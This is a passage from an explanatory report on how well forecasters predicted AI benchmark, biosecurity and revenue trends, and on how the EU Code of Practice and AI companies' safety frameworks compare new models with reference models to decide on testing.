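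More skilled forecasters might not have done much better. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and they gave it only about a one in four chance of being above 50%.

Forecasts for the following year were more accurate, now that Minerva's results had shown how fast scores could rise. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH record reached 69.6%, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

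A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

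### Benchmarks in 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
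| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before this news was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% above. The close match on RE-Bench is also uncertain, because the final score came from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and some of the strongest models had no score.

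Some respondents gave Epoch AI written reasons for their forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified, they argued that coding suited the new reasoning models and that companies were working hard to raise this score. They also noted that scores on other benchmarks had usually kept rising quickly once they started to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, but it can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

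Some respondents called the Cybench tasks hard and did not extrapolate the trend in earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would bring more scrutiny and suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

Respondents were also given an outdated score. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the survey's organisers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If the median respondent had added the same expected gain of 27 points to 45%, the forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large.

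Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, but for Cybench only 70% did.

### Biological and chemical dangers

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that new threats would be too difficult for models. Epoch AI agrees, but says they were wrong to rule out substantial help for people with little training.

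A 30% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. The same respondents gave a 60% chance to a rise from "low" to "medium" in cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. Their average Brier score on the three questions is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. The respondents were also predicting what OpenAI would decide, which depends on the company's caution as well as on the model.

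The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

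Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test asks how to fix problems with laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The median expert's reasoning therefore implied that the risk for 2028 was five times the original estimate.

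The median expert in the study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory experiment. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 77 people forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks.

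| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successful people without AI and four with it. These numbers are so small that the true success rate for the internet group could still have been 12%, as forecast. But the forecast of 27% with AI was clearly too high, because if the true rate had been above 13%, four or fewer successes would have occurred less than 3% of the time.

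People in the first study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Epoch AI cites the first study as evidence that experts underestimate how much AI helps, but the study checked their forecasts only against test scores. Forecasters who use a model's test scores to predict harm may therefore overestimate the harm, even if their forecasts of the scores are too low.

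### Progress from early 2025 to October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
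| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
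| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two questions were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further off. Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He calls this a small error, and it is small next to 28 years, but a six-month forecast is not very accurate if the result takes 18 months.

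Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. The first is a reference class problem. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, as if giving the recent one a credibility factor of 0.5. Suppose an ability doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After 16 months, it has grown fourfold on the old trend or sixteenfold on the new one. A forecast halfway between them would be three doublings, or eightfold growth, which is half the true figure if the new trend continues.

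Todd's second mistake was to think of a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%. If progress is exponential, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

### Does almost everyone underestimate AI?

Older forecasts of AI progress were sometimes too slow and sometimes too fast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that 352 experts surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasts had been too fast. The experts in a 2022 survey did much worse. A comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* notes that they expected some milestones to take five years, but ChatGPT reached them a few months later. The commenter concluded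 that the earlier experts had been lucky. Another explanation is that progress sped up, which would make forecasts based on the earlier pace too slow.

The result also depends on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the boldest public predictions. Four of the five it has settled did not come true in time, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme, so they are likely to be too early. Many are also about jobs and the economy, which may change more slowly than benchmark scores.

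Some careful forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The scenario's revenue figures, however, were too low. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

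Forecasters are also sometimes too optimistic about technology. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Benchmark questions can also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate progress, because a record score can rise but never fall. The MATH record was already 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Counting how often forecasts were too low is therefore fairer than averaging the errors. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest and in the AI Digest survey, seven of nine benchmark forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. If each forecast were independently as likely to be too high as too low, seven or more of the nine would be too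 low about 9% of the time.

The results were not independent, however. One strong new model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once, and a general speed-up makes many forecasts too low at the same time. By the formula for interviews in villages, twelve questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent questions. Asking more people doesn't help, since the 421 respondents all predicted the same five scores. Todd's long list of underestimates is therefore good evidence that progress from 2025 to 2026 surprised people, but much weaker evidence that forecasts made now will be too low.

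### Extending a trend or judging how hard the task is

In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rule had an advantage because many of the 38 settled questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks.

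Forecasts of the time horizon also suggest that people should have trusted the trend more. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the horizon on software tasks, as AISI does on cyber tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that began on April 20, 2026, when the horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The experts' figure implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimated in their insurance plan, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Forecasts from specialists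 can go out of date almost as quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that a forecast made in January for a similar measure was clearly too low by early March.

Extrapolating a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, but a more up-to-date figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

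Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how hard benchmarks would be for AI. Respondents who thought Cybench would be hard predicted too little progress. Epoch AI's analysis of FrontierMath reports that its author had expected a score well above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was reasonable, because about three quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%, which showed that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. The author also thinks that o3's sudden jump influenced this forecast too much. Forecasters can expect too much when they extrapolate from a single jump, which is a very small reference class, and too little when they extrapolate from a long, slow trend.

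### Are forecasts worse for dangerous capabilities?

The AI Digest survey allows the most direct comparison, because the same people made all the forecasts at about the same time. The error on Cybench was 20 points, compared with 13 on OSWorld, 7 on SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 on FrontierMath. But with the correct starting score, the Cybench error might have been about 10 points, smaller than the OSWorld error. Cybench also has only 40 tasks, so a 20-point error is eight tasks.

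The virology forecasts were wrong by more than five years, a serious error for anyone planning safeguards. The largest timing error, about 28 years, was in the AI researchers' forecast for mathematics, which is not a dangerous capability. The forecasts for the laboratory trial were too high.

These cases are too few to show whether forecasts of dangerous capabilities are usually too low. If 80% of such forecasts were too low, researchers would need about 16 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the 5% significance level. So far, forecasts have clearly erred in one direction on only three questions: they were too low for Cybench and the virology test, and too high for the laboratory trial.

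A developer that planned for the median Cybench forecast would have been prepared for a model that solved 25 of the 40 tasks, but by the end of the year the best model solved about 33. The developer could have planned for the upper end of the forecasters' 80% ranges instead, but it would have needed to widen those ranges too, because 30% of them missed the result.

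## Which comparison models do AI companies and regulators use?

Developers have to make decisions about each new model while experts still disagree about reference classes, so the EU and several AI companies have written rules for comparing new models with earlier ones. Most of these rules set how much testing a new model needs based on what testers found in an older one, rather than predicting the new model's score.

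### The EU's safe reference model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

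A chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every signatory to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company may compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions.

1. The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
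2. The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's closed model, so the reference model will usually be one of the company's own.

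The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests.

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
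3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

This reference class has one member, so there is nothing to average. The company only has to show that the new model is no more dangerous than a model it has already accepted. The rule suits a cheaper model in the same family as a flagship, such as Terra or Luna, whose flagship is GPT-5.6 Sol.

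The benchmark test doesn't help a developer that wants to extrapolate from small models to a larger one. Suppose the previous-generation model that solved 39 of the 100 cyberattack tasks is a safe reference model. The family's small models, which solved 6, 12 and 24, could pass the test. But a forecast isn't enough for the larger target model to pass, because the test requires the target's own scores. If the target solved 48 or 54 tasks, it would fail, however safe the small models were.

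### How much lower should the scores be?

Under the Code, companies must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to the comparison to allow for measurement errors and missing information. Samwald and colleagues don't give a number for this margin, but basic statistics gives a rough estimate.

Suppose a new model and a reference model are equally capable, and each would solve 30% of a large pool of tasks. If each attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the new model will score higher 47% of the time by luck. With five independent benchmarks of this kind, there is only about a 4% chance that the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of them, so the test needs some tolerance for error.

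But tolerance also allows some models that are more capable than the reference to pass. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the company would need it to score about 11 points lower than the reference on 100 tasks, or 3.4 points lower on 1,000. If a sibling is only slightly weaker than the flagship, the company would therefore need a large test to reach that confidence.

Differences in elicitation can be larger than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, a 190-fold speedup. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. A company that used the experimental scaffold only for the reference model would conclude that the new model was no more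 capable.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. If it became the reference model, no later model could score higher on Cybench, however capable. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out a test like this. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough for frontier models.

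Another weakness is that small increases can add up. Suppose each new model solves two more tasks than its reference, the company dismisses the increase as minor, and the new model becomes the next reference. If the first reference solved 30 tasks, the model released ten steps later would solve 50. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly rule out such a chain. However, each new reference would have to go through the risk assessment, and a company might struggle to argue that the last model posed no more risk than the first. Comparing every model with the original reference would avoid the problem.

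### What the company no longer has to do

A model that passes the comparison is exempt from several duties.

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
| --- | --- |
| Have independent outside experts test the model | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Update the risk report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
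| Publish a summary of the model's risk report | The model is similarly safe |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | All the company's models are similarly safe |

The company must still assess the model's risks itself, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate. It must explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid. The first two exemptions seem the most questionable, because outside testers are the most likely to notice if the company failed to elicit the new model's full ability.

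A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows its risk is unacceptable. The company then has six months to find a new reference for each model that relied on the old one, or to do all the work it had skipped for that model. If ten small models rely on the same reference, one mistake in its assessment undermines all ten comparisons.

The Code uses a second comparison class for security against theft. A company doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models if each is better at something, for example if a company's model is worse than Kimi K3 at cyberattacks but better at biology.

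### Tests during training and dates for the next tier

Companies that sign the Code must start testing a model before it is finished. They must choose and justify "trigger points" at which they will run lighter evaluations. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a decision to give more people access. If the results are worrying, the company must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

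In the running example, the developer might test the checkpoints from halfway and three quarters of the way through training, which scored 20 and 25. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for elicitation, so a low score at a trigger point is weaker evidence of safety than a low score in the full assessment.

Anthropic treated wider access as a trigger for reviewing Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before making an early version widely available to staff on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had never before held such a review before giving staff wide access to a model.

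The Code does require one forecast about more capable models. Companies must divide each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies must also state their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) template for a company safety framework has a section for these estimates and another for similarly safe models.

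If the next tier began at 50 tasks, the best score in the example would rise from 39 to 50 in about four and a half months, based on the time trend of 15 more tasks every six months. The straight line through the checkpoints can't be used to estimate that date because it stops at 30 tasks, when the training run ends. The developer could report both extrapolations, but the Code contains no rule for choosing between them.

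The forecast can affect decisions because a company has to take measures before going further if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable. It must also leave a margin for uncertainty when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues list the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a factor to consider. A developer whose earlier forecasts were typically ten tasks too low would have reason to treat a forecast of 42 as 52.

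### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, is the company's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version required a sixfold "scaling buffer", intended to keep evaluations ahead of the model's growing abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer. It lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time.

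The policy also set out when to test again. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risky areas had improved by at least a factor of four in effective compute.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

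The first version already had the fourfold trigger but required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

Effective compute measures performance in units of training compute. If better data make a model perform as well as one trained with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times as high, even if the actual compute hasn't changed. This avoids the main weakness of raw compute as a reference class, but it requires choosing tests to measure performance. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

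In the running example, the score doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a fourfold increase multiplies it by about 1.5, taking a model that solves 24 tasks to 36. The rule is less reassuring for abilities that appear past a threshold. Du and colleagues found such a threshold on exam questions, at a loss of about 2.2. In the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in compute closes a quarter of the gap to a loss of 1.7, using 3.9 times the compute would take a model from a loss of 2.21 to 2.13. The model would cross the threshold, but the first condition would not require a new assessment.

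However, a series of small increases would eventually require an assessment, because each new model was compared with the last fully assessed one. If two successive releases each raised effective compute by a factor of 2.5, the second would have 6.25 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and would need an assessment.

Anthropic used calendar time to account for post-training because it had no better measure of post-training's effect. But capabilities can grow a lot in six months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows 2.4-fold in six months.

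Under version 2.2, Anthropic also asked staff to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and better elicitation before the next round of tests. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

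### From a multiple to a judgement

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also requires the company, when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The rule doesn't define "significantly" or specify a multiple of compute.

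In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic compares a new public model with all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. This avoids repeating work, but the baseline can rise with each system card, so a series of small improvements may never count as significant. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group if it can justify the grouping.

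Anthropic applied the newer rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the best model in the latest Risk Report. It then assessed each risk separately. For help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, it considered the two models' profiles effectively similar. Scores on two long virology tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94. On a virology test that includes images, the score rose from 0.483 to 0.574, which would be hard to call minor under the EU's benchmark test. However, the Code's comparison is used to excuse a model from some checks, while Anthropic's rule requires the company to explain its reasoning.

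Anthropic's policy also allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if a decision to go ahead rests partly on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. A competitor's model is a poor safety standard because each company could use the others to justify its own next step. All the companies' models could then become more dangerous while each stayed close to the average.

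### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with multiples of effective compute and later dropped them. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the running example, a model that solves 24 tasks would solve about 30 after a twofold increase, 36 after Anthropic's fourfold increase and 41 after a sixfold increase.

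OpenAI's April 2025 version instead covers every frontier model the company plans to release. Comparison with earlier models matters mainly for minor updates and for distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. Both need a new evaluation if their abilities increase unexpectedly. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires a risk assessment for each new frontier model, and another for later versions of that model with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.

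These rules are more flexible than a fixed multiple, and they can take account of improvements in post-training. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed them, because reasonable people could disagree about whether an improvement is "material". A fourfold increase is easier to verify once the company has chosen its tests.

### An index made from hundreds of benchmarks

Anthropic has tried to make one part of this judgement more quantitative. Its policy treats AI doubling the pace of AI progress as a major threshold. Version 3.1 gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of each unit of compute, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

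Choosing a baseline is another reference class problem. Version 3.0 used the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 instead uses the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

Anthropic used to rule out that its models had reached this threshold by showing that they failed certain research tasks, but Mythos Preview and the models just before it did too well on those tasks for this to work. In section 2.3.6 of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic therefore introduced a measure of how quickly its models had been improving. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one number.

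The index uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which people answer different questions. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how steeply scores rise. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, though its estimate is less certain if it has taken only a few.

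Anthropic's version combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and the public data, so the two are only weakly linked. Its numbers aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. Suppose a is 0.1 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 100. A model with a capability of 150 would score 99.3% and one with a capability of 170 would score 99.9%, which makes them hard to distinguish. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the range for Mythos Preview was wide.

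### Measuring a bend with a few models

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plotted its models' index scores against time, leaving out any model that did not improve on the previous best. It split the trend at one model, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and a ratio of 2 would mean the index was rising twice as fast as before.

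Anthropic split the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. A made-up example shows how a single model can produce such a range. Suppose six models released at equal intervals have index values of 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 and 128, and the developer fits a separate line to each part of the trend.

| Model at which the trend is split | Rise per model before | Rise per model after | Slope ratio |
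| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third (108) | 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Fourth (112) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Fifth (116) | 4 | 12 | 3 |

All three ratios come from the same jump at the end, and a later split leaves fewer ordinary steps to dilute that jump. An error in the last model's index would also change the ratios. If the true value were 122 instead of 128, the ratio in the bottom row would be 1.5, and if it were 134, the ratio would be 4.5.

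Anthropic also tested how much the result depended on the data by removing groups of benchmarks and models. To see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend, it repeated the calculation for each earlier release date using only the data available then. The system card describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when groups were removed, but notes in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. It doesn't give separate ratios for the different datasets. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

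Later models can show whether a bend was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. In the example, a seventh model with an index of 132 would lower the ratio in the bottom row from 3 to 2, while one with an index of 140 would leave it at 3. In version 3.4 of the policy, a footnote to Anthropic's definition of the threshold reads "Over at least three model generations", apparently so that one unusual model is not enough to meet it.

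### How Anthropic explained the bend

A slope ratio near or above 2 looks like the doubling described in the policy, but the threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI was not a plausible cause.

The most direct reason was that Anthropic had traced the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the research was commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

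The second reason was that the bend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from older models. This is a fair point about what the ratio measures, but it also means that any research speedup from Mythos Preview will appear in the index only when its successors arrive.

Anthropic argued that faster work by individuals doesn't speed up progress equally, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain is needed to double it, the power is ln 2 / ln 40,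 or about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30%. The argument depends heavily on that power, since at 0.5 a fourfold gain would be enough for a doubling.

Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or that people had supplied the main idea. Anthropic noted that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

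Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident about this than for any earlier model. It based the decision mainly on its extensive use of the model, not on the slope ratio, and judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior ones. The comparison class was therefore the company's own employees instead of earlier models. In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

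## How can one choose among rival reference classes in practice?

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model whose estimated success rate on the developer's cyberattack suite is 20% or more. A new model solves 2 of 20 tasks. With the five earlier families as the reference class, Bühlmann's formula gives an estimate of 16.4%, so the policy doesn't require them. But a colleague argues that the new model's design has more in common with the three strongest families, which solved 30%, 40% and 50% of the tasks. Using only those three raises the estimate to 29.1%, which is high enough to require the stronger safeguards.

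### Why the narrower class changes the decision

| | Five families | Three strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class average | 30% | 40% |
| Variance of single results (W) | 0.19 | 0.233 |
| Variance between families (B) | 0.02 | 0.0067 |
| K = W/B | 9.5 | 35 |
| Z after 20 tasks | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Estimate | 16.4% | 29.1% |

The higher class average alone would not change the decision. With an average of 40% and the old Z of 0.68, the estimate would be 19.7%, just under the limit. The rest of the difference comes from the weights. The three strongest families have similar success rates, so the formula treats more of the new model's low score as luck and doubles the class average's weight to 0.64.

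With the narrow class, even a model that solved none of the 20 tasks would get an estimate of 25.5%, so no result could bring the estimate below 20%. The three families are also alike partly because the colleague picked the top three, which makes B smaller and K larger. The argument from design therefore has to be convincing without the scores.

### When the result doesn't fit the class

The formula can be used to combine a result with any class, so the developer has to check separately whether the two are compatible. If the new model's true success rate were 30%, the rate of the weakest family in the narrow class, it would have a 3.5% chance of solving two or fewer of 20 tasks. That chance would be 0.4% at a true rate of 40%, and 68% at 10%, the rate of the weakest family in the broad class.

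Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. Either the model doesn't belong with the three strongest families, or the testers didn't elicit its full ability. If it doesn't belong, the developer should use the broader class. If the elicitation was poor, the score of 2 is too low and so are both estimates.

Poor elicitation can easily have an effect this large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a software benchmark with their simple scaffold. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions.

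Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest several ways to tell weak ability from weak elicitation.

1. Run a reference model through the same procedure. If a model known to solve 40% of the tasks also solves only two of these 20, the set-up is almost certainly at fault.
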